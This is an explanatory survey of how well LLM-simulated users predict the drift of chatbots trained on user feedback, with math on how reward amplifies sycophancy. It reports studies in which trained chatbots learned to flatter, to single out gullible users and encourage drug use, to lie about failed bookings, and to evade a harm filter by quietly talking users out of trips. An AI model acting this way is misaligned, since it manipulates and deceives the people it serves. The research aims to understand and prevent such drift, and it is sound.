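# How well LLM-simulated users predict what happens when AI models learn from real users

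## How models learn from their users, and why researchers simulate those users

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model in stages, first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Traditionally, developers paid people to score the answers. Companies now also take scores from the reactions of ordinary users, which creates a *feedback loop* in which the model's answers affect what users do, what users do becomes training data, and the retrained model goes back to the users. *Drift* is a change in the model's behaviour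 over successive rounds of such training. It can go in directions that nobody chose, such as toward flattery or manipulation.

Studying drift with real people is slow, expensive and sometimes harmful, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. It is hard to tell whether such a *simulated user* reacts enough like a person to forecast drift, partly because "forecast" can mean several things.

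### Once round the loop

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he quarrelled with his sister over who should look after their mother at Christmas, and asks whether he was right. The model answers that they both had a point and suggests he ring her. This annoys him, so he taps thumbs-down. The model tells another user with a similar quarrel that she did nothing wrong, and she taps thumbs-up. The developer stores both conversations with their ratings.

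Two taps are of little use by themselves, and most answers get no tap at all. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a separate model that learns from the stored reactions to predict how likely a user is to approve of a given answer. Its prediction serves as the *reward signal*, the number that training is meant to raise. In the next round, the chatbot writes several answers to a question about a family quarrel, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot slightly more likely to write answers like those that scored best. If users generally liked hearing that they were right, the chatbot will tell them so more often. Developers then release the updated model, which gives a more agreeable answer to the next person with a difficult sister, and users' taps on the new answers are collected in turn.

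Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a real loop of this kind at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot can give an answer a heart. The team trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart, using a million examples from live traffic. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the model's answer and a label for heart or no heart. The chatbot then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the selected one was used to update the model. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the heart reward model had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Combining rewards in this way is normal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals are meant to capture. OpenAI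 published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with, flatter or validate users because it pleases them, regardless of the truth or the effect on them.

The tap stands in for whether the man and his sister made up, which nothing in the example measures. A model can therefore get more approving taps without helping him. Raising the reward signal without improving what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

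### Who reacts, and how

Paid annotators and users differ in more than their wages. Annotators follow written guidelines and usually judge answers outside any conversation of their own, while a user judges an answer to a question he or she actually had. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give the reasons why companies find users attractive: their feedback is free, it keeps coming, it lines up with the commercial wish for satisfied customers, and it allows the model to suit individual tastes. They also point to a danger. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so it can only pick up tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's message gives a good deal away. The man with the sister has told the chatbot about his family, his temper and the answer he hopes for, and training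 can latch on to tactics that work on people like him. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves give away something similar.)

*Explicit feedback* is a deliberate rating such as a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues call their hearts "implicit", but they are explicit in this sense because users press them on purpose. Such ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as thumbs, and that asking for it frequently can make people less satisfied. At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart.

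*Implicit feedback* is anything a developer can infer from what users do, such as complaining, keeping an edit or leaving. The user's next message is the richest source. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages the user tried again with a correction or comment, in 4.8% they just repeated the request, and in 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages. A developer who trains on follow-up messages therefore learns mainly from dissatisfaction, while one who trains on hearts learns from delight, which at Meta was concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The same chatbot with the same users could change in different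 ways depending on which signal the developer uses.

Implicit signals can be misinterpreted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding assistants, treats a rephrased request as a rejection of the previous answer. It uses a language model to find such signals and to judge separately whether the user was being fair, since people also reject answers that did exactly what they asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi trained on the content of users' follow-ups, which improved performance on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Chang and colleagues instead recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers reading chatbot answers. With those traces, a reward model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone.

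### How to build a simulated user

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) defines a simulator in general terms, as a function π that takes a state (T, U, S, H) and returns an action A. T is the user's task, U is what is known about the user, S is the system and H is the history so far. In the quarrel example, T is finding out who was right, U might be "45, proud, close to his mother", S is a chatbot with thumbs buttons, and H is the conversation up to now. The action could be another message, a tap on a thumbs button, or leaving the chat. Engineers used to write π by hand as a set of rules, which took a lot of labour, and the rules worked poorly on new subjects.

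A *role-playing simulator* replaces the rules with a general-purpose language model and a prompt. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical prompt. It tells the model that it is a human user and gives it a task, a goal, the chat history and guidelines on how to behave. The default guidelines call for vague opening requests, little effort and occasional mistakes. Before each message, the model must summarise the assistant's current answer and write out what a user in that position would be thinking. It outputs an agreed signal once the goal is reached or looks hopeless. The description of the person is called the *persona*. It can specify only a manner, such as an impatient user who tells the assistant to stop explaining, or a careless typist who garbles about one word in five. It can also describe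 a real person. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of 530 actual participants from profiles those people had supplied.

The method is popular largely because it needs no human data. Its weakness is that the model playing the user has had long training as a helpful assistant, and the simulated users reflect that training. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users, sums up the complaint in the literature that prompted users are too polite, too wordy and too tidy.

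A *fine-tuned simulator* is trained on what real users wrote. Suh and colleagues took WildChat and removed duplicates, non-English conversations and openings that many people had pasted in. Of the 301,396 conversations left, they used 268,636 for training and kept the rest, all from other users, for validation and testing. The model is given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the person wanted, and is trained to predict only the user's side, including when the person leaves. On conversations from users outside the training data, training lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word-fragment, from 7.4 to 4.2. That is roughly the difference between guessing among seven equally likely continuations and guessing among four.

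Researchers currently use both fine-tuned simulators and prompted general models. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares several fine-tuned simulators with prompted general models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of the fine-tuned simulators, HumanLM, is meant to reproduce users' underlying goals, opinions and emotions as well as their wording.

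A fine-tuned simulator may not stay realistic as the assistant changes, and a drifting model changes by definition. The WildChat users in that training set were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Suh and colleagues point out that an assistant that changes during training can steer the simulator into conversations unlike those in its training data, where the simulated users become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit their errors.

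The source of the reward also matters. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the simulated user only talks, and two other language models score the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. Williams and colleagues used the simulated user's own approval as the reward. Only the second design simulates the whole loop, in which users both talk to the model and supply the approval it learns from, so its simulator must rate like a person as well as write like one.

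### Why not use people

Kirk and colleagues paid their 530 participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for some 8,500 conversations. A single training run by Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days, and they did sixteen runs. At the same rate per conversation, hiring people would have cost roughly £65,000 for one run and £1 million for all sixteen. This comparison is rough because the conversations differ in length and kind, but hiring people would still be expensive after any plausible correction.

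Studying drift with real users also takes time, because drift happens over rounds and the users in each round must interact with the model produced by the previous one. Researchers therefore cannot run the rounds in parallel. They also cannot rerun the experiment on the same people with one setting changed, because participants tire and learn, as Balog and Zhai note. Simulated users can be reset before each run.

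Companies with live products avoid much of this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, can retrain its model on users' reactions and ship it every five hours. They prefer live users because it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". Researchers outside such companies can rarely train models on live users.

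A proper experiment on drift could also harm its participants, because it would expose them, round after round, to a model that the experimenter expects to get worse. Even one conversation can affect people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict were afterwards about half a point less willing to repair it and a full point more convinced that they were right. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher and were more likely to come back, which a feedback loop would reward. Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users talk about drug use and violence, wrote that repeatedly deploying a model to real people would be very costly and "may run into ethical issues".

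Safeguards let researchers study manipulation on people, but they also limit what the studies can show. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, had participants imagine themselves in hypothetical scenarios, and fully debriefed them afterwards. These safeguards seem right, but the exclusions leave out many of the people a drifting model might hurt most, and participants have nothing at stake in a hypothetical scenario. Researchers therefore have the least human data to check simulations against in the cases where simulation is most appealing.

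### Five things a simulation may be asked to show

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker examines the view that a model should be judged by its fitness for a particular purpose. Simulated users should be judged the same way. A researcher simulating a feedback loop may want to show that a kind of drift is possible, which direction it takes, how large it gets, how quickly it happens, or whom it harms. A population of simulated users can be valid for one of these claims but useless for another.

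Simulated users need the least realism when a study aims only to show that something can happen. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to single out *gameable users*, those whom harmful means can lead to positive feedback, even when they made up 2% of the simulated population. They acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but their argument requires only that a few real people react that way, and it is hard to doubt that a few do. The set-up did not guarantee the result, because training started from a model with safety training, which had to arrive at the harmful answers by chance. The result should still hold when the persona is rephrased, because drift that disappears with rephrasing reflects the wording rather than the simulated user. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language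 models in social simulation, accepts exploratory uses on the condition that the finding holds when the prompt is reworded.

To predict the direction in which a model will change, simulated users must on balance prefer the same kind of answer as real users. Balog and Zhai observe that ranking two systems demands less of a simulator than measuring how useful either one is, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change their order. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to rerun behavioural experiments with language models as participants. In the largest, covering 156 studies, models matched the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The second figure is more worrying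 for a feedback loop because training amplifies any consistent preference. If simulated users care about something that real users don't, the simulation could produce drift that real users wouldn't cause.

The size of an effect is even harder to predict. Hullman and colleagues report that in two large comparisons the simulated effects correlated with the human ones, at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but were too large. If simulated users exaggerate people's taste for flattery in the first round, they train a more flattering model for the second, so the size of the error can change between rounds. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) urges researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and an estimate of size means little without them.

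A simulation can show how many rounds of training it takes for harm to appear. To convert that into weeks, a researcher must know how many people use the product, how often they react and how often the developer retrains the model. Simulated users usually give a rating whenever the experiment calls for one, whereas at Meta's rate, a thousand answers would yield about one heart. Even a simulator that matched human preferences perfectly could therefore be very wrong about when the harm would appear.

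To predict who will be harmed, researchers need simulated users who match the real mix of people and weaknesses, and who reveal those weaknesses in their messages as real people would. A simulation can be accurate on average and still get the vulnerable users wrong, because they may be a small minority. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many gameable users a real chatbot has. Simulators trained on real conversations can also miss vulnerable users. The version of WildChat that Suh and colleagues used excluded conversations that automatic filters had flagged as toxic, which may have removed some of the most troubled users.

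## What a simulated population must get right to predict drift

A model trained on real users learns only from their conversations, its own answers and any feedback that follows. A simulated population can therefore be wrong about people in many ways and still predict drift well. A few lines of algebra show which errors affect the prediction.

### From feedback to drift

Let x stand for everything the model can see when it answers, meaning the user's message, the conversation before it and any stored notes about the person. Let y be an answer, and r(x, y) the average feedback that users in situation x give to y. Developers usually train a model to earn better feedback while penalising it for straying far from the old model. If training finds the best possible compromise between the two, the new model has a known form:

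new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here old(y | x) is the probability that the old model gives answer y in situation x, β measures how strongly training favors reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the feedback that answer gets.

Now take any trait of an answer and call it g. For the man who quarrelled with his sister, g could be 1 if the answer tells him he did nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and Z is close to 1 + β times the average of r. Substituting these gives

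average of g, new model ≈ average of g, old model + β × Cov(g, r)

The covariance, Cov(g, r), is the average of g × r minus the product of the averages of g and r, taken over the old model's answers to x. It is positive when answers with the trait get better feedback on average than the others. For a yes-or-no trait that the old model shows with probability p, it equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average feedback between answers with the trait and answers without it. If the old model never shows a trait, the covariance is zero, so this kind of training cannot amplify the trait, however much users would have liked it.

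Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result and apply it to models that agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual term for training on people's judgements.) They also show that, for any β, the change is exactly Cov(g, exp(βr)) divided by Z. If a developer instead has the model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the old model's answers that score no higher than the given answer.

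### A worked example

Suppose the old model validates 10% of people who describe a quarrel, and β is 5. Ordinary users rate validating answers 0.2 lower than other answers, perhaps because they wanted advice. Another 2% of users are gameable and rate validating answers 0.6 higher. The model can recognise gameable users from what they write.

Training multiplies the odds of validation by exp(5 × −0.2), or about 0.37, for ordinary users and by exp(5 × 0.6), or about 20, for gameable users.

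| Users | Share | Feedback gap for validation | Validated before | Validated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | −0.2 | 10% | 4% |
| Gameable | 2% | +0.6 | 10% | 69% |
| All | 100% | −0.18 | 10% | 5% |

The model now validates most of the people who are easiest to harm this way, even though the overall rate alone would suggest that training had halved the problem. A simulation without the gameable 2% of users, the smallest share that Williams and colleagues tried, would predict a fall to 4%, almost exactly matching the overall rate. A simulation that gave every user the population's average taste would also predict about 4% for everyone. Neither would predict the high rate among the most vulnerable users.

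The result depends on the model being able to tell the groups apart. If gameable users wrote exactly like everyone else, the model would have to treat everyone alike, and validation would fall to 4% for gameable users too. A simulation therefore overstates how easily a model can single out these users if they announce weaknesses that real people would only hint at.

The covariances in this example are −0.018 for ordinary users and +0.054 for gameable ones. Multiplying each by β and adding the result to 10% would give 1% and 37%, instead of 4% and 69%. The covariance correctly predicts the direction of the change here, but it predicts the size poorly once training is this strong.

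Shapira and colleagues prove that, with hard enough training, even the direction of drift can differ from what average feedback suggests. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections earn nothing and the other 5% earn 4. Agreement has the higher average reward, and training at β = 0.5 makes it more common. At β = 1, the few highly rewarded corrections have more influence, and agreement becomes less common. A simulator that reproduces the average feedback for each kind of answer but not the rare high rewards would wrongly predict more agreement at β = 1.

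The strength of preferences also matters in the same way when developers learn the reward from comparisons between two answers. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, and 1% of the time in the rest. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the standard reward model gives it a lower average score because it fits the lopsided losses with a very large difference in score. Simulated users who pick the right winner in most pairs, but get the strength of the preference wrong, could therefore still train a model in the wrong direction.

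### Does the gap predict the direction?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

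Shapira and colleagues then had a different model answer the same prompts and used a reward model to pick the best of N answers. As N grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap measured beforehand had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others, so the gap had predicted the direction of the change. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test covered only a single round with a fixed reward. Some of the gap may also come from style, since a model told to agree probably writes more warmly, and the study did not control for that.

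They also conjecture that rewards will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Their experiments do not test this. If they are right, ordinary users will push a model further towards agreement than paid annotators do, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions. Simulations could miss this effect. A language model playing a man who believes that muscle turns into fat was still trained on the correct answer, and may reward a correction that the real man would have resented.

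### Who bothers to rate

So far every user has rated every answer. Let q(x, y) be the probability that a user rates at all, and s(x, y) the average score from those who do. If a developer counts silence as zero, as Meta did with its hearts, the feedback in the formula becomes

r(x, y) = q(x, y) × s(x, y)

An answer can earn more reward because people like it better or because it comes at a moment when people tend to rate. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often give one as a conversation ends. Without a reward for hearts, 0.72% of the chatbot's messages contained "bye". The share rose to 2.0% with a small weight on hearts and 2.8% with a larger one. Both rewarded versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

 

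A simulated user who rates every answer would never have produced this drift. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving conversational models in production, describes a related case in which users often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer at the end. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score wordy answers higher than clarifying questions.

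Some developers discard unrated answers instead of counting them as zero. How often each group rates then determines how much its preferences affect training. Suppose the model in the worked example could not tell the two groups apart. Validation would become more common for everyone if gameable users rated more than about sixteen times as often as the rest, because they would make up over a quarter of the raters.

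Users who leave ratings are an unrepresentative sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users rate when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system where 34% of answers were good according to the raw ratings, but the corrected estimate was 83%.

### Levels and effects

An error of almost fifty points might not affect a forecast of drift at all. If a simulated user's feedback is off by the same amount for every answer to x, every term in the formula is multiplied by the same factor. Z(x) cancels that factor, so the trained model is the same.

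*Level fidelity* is how closely a simulator matches how often people do something, such as tapping thumbs-up. *Effect fidelity* is how closely it matches the change in people's behaviour when the model's behaviour changes, such as how many more thumbs-up they give once the model starts validating them. The feedback gap is an effect, so predicting drift depends on effect fidelity. Prompted simulators tend to produce users who are too polite. This doesn't change the feedback gap if the users are equally polite about every answer, but if they mainly hide annoyance, the gap between good and bad answers shrinks.

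Constant biases in simulated users' scores cancel out when users compare answers, but may not when users apply a fixed standard. For example, a man might give a thumbs-up to any answer he privately scores at 6 or more out of 10. If he scores a blunt answer 5 and a flattering one 7, he gives a thumbs-up only to the flattering one. A simulated version of him that is two points more generous scores them 7 and 9 and gives both a thumbs-up, so the data don't reflect his preference for flattery. A version that is two points harsher gives neither a thumbs-up. All three would pick the flattering answer if asked which was better.

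A bias can also be constant within one kind of task but differ between tasks. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the task, without learning much about which answers are good.

Errors in the size of the gap never cancel. Doubling every gap has the same effect as doubling β. In the worked example, if the simulated gameable users had a gap of 1.2 instead of 0.6, validation would rise to 98% instead of 69%.

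### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers mostly check simulators on levels, meaning how closely simulated answers match real ones, because levels are easy to check. They take a close match as a sign that the simulator will also react realistically to something new. Li and Ji (2026) tested that inference in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of eleven messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models played each participant from a profile that included age, education and politics. Li and Ji measured how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones and, separately, how closely the simulated effect of each intervention matched the real effect.

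The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimates worse. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments with 20,785 people. Li and Ji chose their prompts using only people who had seen no intervention. Anyone who tunes a simulator on conversations with a current chatbot and then uses it to predict reactions to a future one is in a similar position.

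The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for opinions. The experiment measured behaviour by whether people did a tedious task to get trees planted. People's opinions and actions were only loosely connected, but the models tied them together more tightly and seemed to infer what someone would do from what that person believed. A simulated chatbot user might similarly leave whenever it is annoyed, while a real user would complain and stay. The study covers only climate change, and the models it tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and are now old. Newer or fine-tuned simulators may do better, but someone has to show that they predict effects more accurately.

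*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, examines A/B tests, which randomly show users one of two versions of something. On headline tests from the Upworthy Research Archive, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people.

Persson and colleagues closed the gap by calibrating the simulated responses. They used human data to learn what real response to expect for a given kind of person and simulated response, then applied that conversion to both versions and compared the results. Calibration removes errors of level and scale, but it assumes that the simulated response captures everything about the change that affects people and that the conversion still holds in the new setting. Past experiments can show that the first assumption fails, but only for changes that people have already seen. Persson and colleagues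 conclude that researchers still need human data for new changes.

The evidence about direction is more encouraging. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users predicted which version would win an A/B test. Predicting the winner is enough for choosing between two web pages, but not for finding a small group that reacts the opposite way from the majority.

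### Measuring again after each round

Training changes the covariance, so even a perfect measurement of it goes out of date. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as training pushes harder, the rate of change at each point equals the covariance under the model at that point. For the gameable users, the covariance starts at 0.054, peaks at 0.15 when the model validates half of them, and falls to about 0.13 when it validates 69%. These changes are predictable as long as users stay the same. Another round with the same feedback would take validation from 69% to 98%.

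But users may change. If the gameable users had tired of constant validation and now rated it 0.1 lower than other answers, the second round would instead bring it down to 58%. Simulated users can also change for artificial reasons. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds that two simulated users with identical personas can turn into different people under different conditions, a problem known as user drift.

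People also change what they ask. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model's drafts are more often excellent. On difficult requests, the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. A hundred people try each model with a routine email. Those who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get an ordinary one return with another routine request, and the rest leave.

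In the second turn, the older model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and succeeds 83% of the time. The newer model gets 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones, and succeeds 72% of the time. The newer model looks worse because people trusted it with harder work. It would have scored 88% on the older model's requests, so its better performance adds about 4 points and the harder mix of requests subtracts about 16.

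A model can also reward hack by steering people towards requests it handles well, which raises its average feedback without improving its responses to any of them. A test with simulated users can detect this, unlike a test on a fixed set of prompts, because simulated users choose their next message in response to the model. But Hannah Li points out that they may choose differently from people and so produce a different mix of requests.

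Small differences of this kind can grow. In a simplified model of a conversation, how much of a disturbance remains depends on how strongly users react to the AI's last answer, multiplied by how strongly the AI reacts to the user's last message. If the product is 0.5, about 3% of a disturbance remains after five exchanges. If simulated users react more strongly and raise the product to 0.8, about a third remains. Above 1, disturbances grow with every exchange.

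The quantity that sets the initial direction of drift in round t is therefore

average over x in round t of Cov(g, r in round t), taken over the answers of the model in round t

The situations, the answers and the feedback can all change from one training round to the next, so calibrating simulated users against people once, before training starts, checks them only for the first round. To check them for the second, researchers need real people to use and rate the model that the first round produced. Those people must include enough of the rare users whose feedback opposes that of most users.

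## What happened when chatbots were trained on simulated feedback

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues simulated the whole feedback loop. Researchers had already studied recommender systems in a similar way, but this study became the model for work on chatbots. Within a few rounds, a chatbot with ordinary safety training learned to encourage drug use, lie about flight bookings and endorse extreme political views. Some of this behavior followed directly from how the experimenters described the simulated users. The rest is more informative because it emerged during training without being built into those descriptions.

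### One round of training

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each round it held 160 short conversations. A language model then read each conversation and predicted how the user would rate the chatbot's latest answer, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so 50% on a 6, 30% on a 7 and 20% on an 8 gave a rating of 6.7.

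The team treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that uses individual good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers. This made the chatbot more likely to write answers like those in the top ten and less likely to write ones like those in the bottom ten. The next round used the updated chatbot and new conversation openings, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

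The team ranked conversations instead of having simulated users tap a feedback button, because language models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as people do.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening situations so that the chatbot never saw the same one twice. The situations covered four settings.

| Setting | Openings | What the experimenters specified | What the chatbot learned |
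|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Gameable users want approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 12,800 | Users dislike errors and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, stall, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on risky acts | 25,600 | Users who take the risk enjoy it, then rate the chatbot | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | 12,800 | Users prefer answers that match their ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

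The Llama model also simulated the raters in three of the settings, so the chatbot and the simulated users may have favored similar responses. For advice on risky acts, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because the users Llama simulated were not realistic enough. Chatbots built on Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also drifted, so the result doesn't seem to depend on using the same model for both chatbot and user.

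### What the experimenters put in

In therapy talk, the prompt for simulating a gameable overspender's ratings describes a user who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The prompt for an ordinary overspender describes the opposite preference. The experimenters therefore built in the difference in feedback between harmful and harmless answers, which drives drift. They did not find that some users reward harmful advice.

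The experimenters also let the chatbot tell users apart by giving it notes on each person, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. Claude had to include a trait in these notes suggesting that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot if they were gameable, and independent if they were not.

The risky-advice setting took the most engineering. After the chatbot's first answer, an LLM estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the program used that probability to draw the outcome at random. Simulated users who went ahead were told they had enjoyed it, which raised their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. A real person who starts gambling on a chatbot's advice may well lose money before rating anything.

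### What training found

None of these prompts included an instruction to treat users differently. In one check, the researchers tested a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users on two sets of notes about the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

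The word "gullible" in the notes might seem to make gameable users too easy to identify, so the team tried other cues. In one version, gameable users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target them faster than before, perhaps because a note about gullibility had made it more careful. A chatbot can evidently learn to use any cue that predicts approval of harmful answers, whether or not the cue looks like a weakness.

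In another version, the chatbot had no notes and the opening messages gave only faint hints about the user. It struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but managed in two-turn ones. When the opening messages were identical, it could tell users apart only by their replies, and it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

In these variants, half the users were gameable, whereas the experiment with 2% gameable users included the notes about gullibility. A small group is harder to exploit when the chatbot often mistakes other people for its members. At the error rates just given, a population with 2% gameable users would have about thirteen harmful conversations with ordinary users for each one with a gameable user. Ordinary users would mark those answers down, and training would probably make the chatbot more cautious. Williams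 and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the mix of users. Their experiments show that a chatbot can target a rare group that is clearly labelled or a common group that isn't, but real gameable users are probably both rare and unlabelled.

The drift also spread to settings the chatbot had not been trained in. A chatbot trained only on risky advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to a booking setting.

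### Safety data, filters and tests

Developers would try to fix such a chatbot, so the team tested two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to improve the chatbot's behavior in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

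Williams and colleagues present this as subtler manipulation that the filter encouraged, and it probably is in part. But the booking tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. The chatbot went further than that by talking people out of a trip and deceptively hiding the reason, but the instruction pushed it in that direction. If the same tactic appeared without that instruction, it would be better evidence that the tactic came from training alone.

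The team also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In one, the chatbot answers quiz questions that come with the user's own guess, and in another it comments on a poem the user claims to have written. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as before, and with 2% gameable users the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the chatbot remained harmful in therapy conversations. This result depends less than the others on whether the simulated users are realistic, because if a chatbot misbehaves only with certain people, a test that includes nobody like them will miss it, whatever caused the behaviour.

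### Is a small minority enough?

Williams and colleagues argue that a few real users of this kind are enough, and they give reasons to expect that some exist. People may like validation, rate advice before they see its consequences, not see what the chatbot did, or reward bad answers on purpose. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training models on human judgements can teach them to mislead the people who judge them.

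This supports the claim that targeted harm is possible, but it doesn't show how large the harm would be. In the most harmful subjects, nearly all conversations with gameable users ended up harmful, but almost any steady preference would eventually lead to that result. Suppose the formula from the previous section is applied every round with β at 5. If gameable users rate validation 0.6 higher than other answers, its frequency rises from 1% to 99% in just over three rounds. If they rate it only 0.06 higher, the same rise takes about 31 rounds. Training until ratings level off leads to the same end point in both cases.

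User approval was the only reward in the simulation, apart from a small penalty for length, whereas real products also reward other things. At Meta, the drift towards goodbyes that Han and colleagues measured became repetitive, with lines such as "bye, sending love!", only when hearts were given the higher weight. Goodbyes and drug advice are different behaviours, and the comparison doesn't show which would grow faster, but it does show that much depends on the weight a developer gives to approval.

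The simulation is an even weaker guide to how fast models would learn from real users. Labels came from 20 of every 160 conversations (12.5%), whereas about 1–3% of real users leave explicit feedback. The ratings were also unusually precise, because averaging over probabilities can rank a conversation at 7.31 above one at 7.29, a difference that a person choosing between two buttons can't express.

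Picking the extremes may also have given the gameable minority extra influence. With 2% gameable users, about three of 160 conversations would involve one. If the chatbot pleased those three users enough to put their conversations in the top ten, they would supply 30% of the positive examples. Real feedback could be skewed in a similar way if delighted users rate more often, but this simulation cannot show how strong that effect is among real people.

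### Other models, other methods

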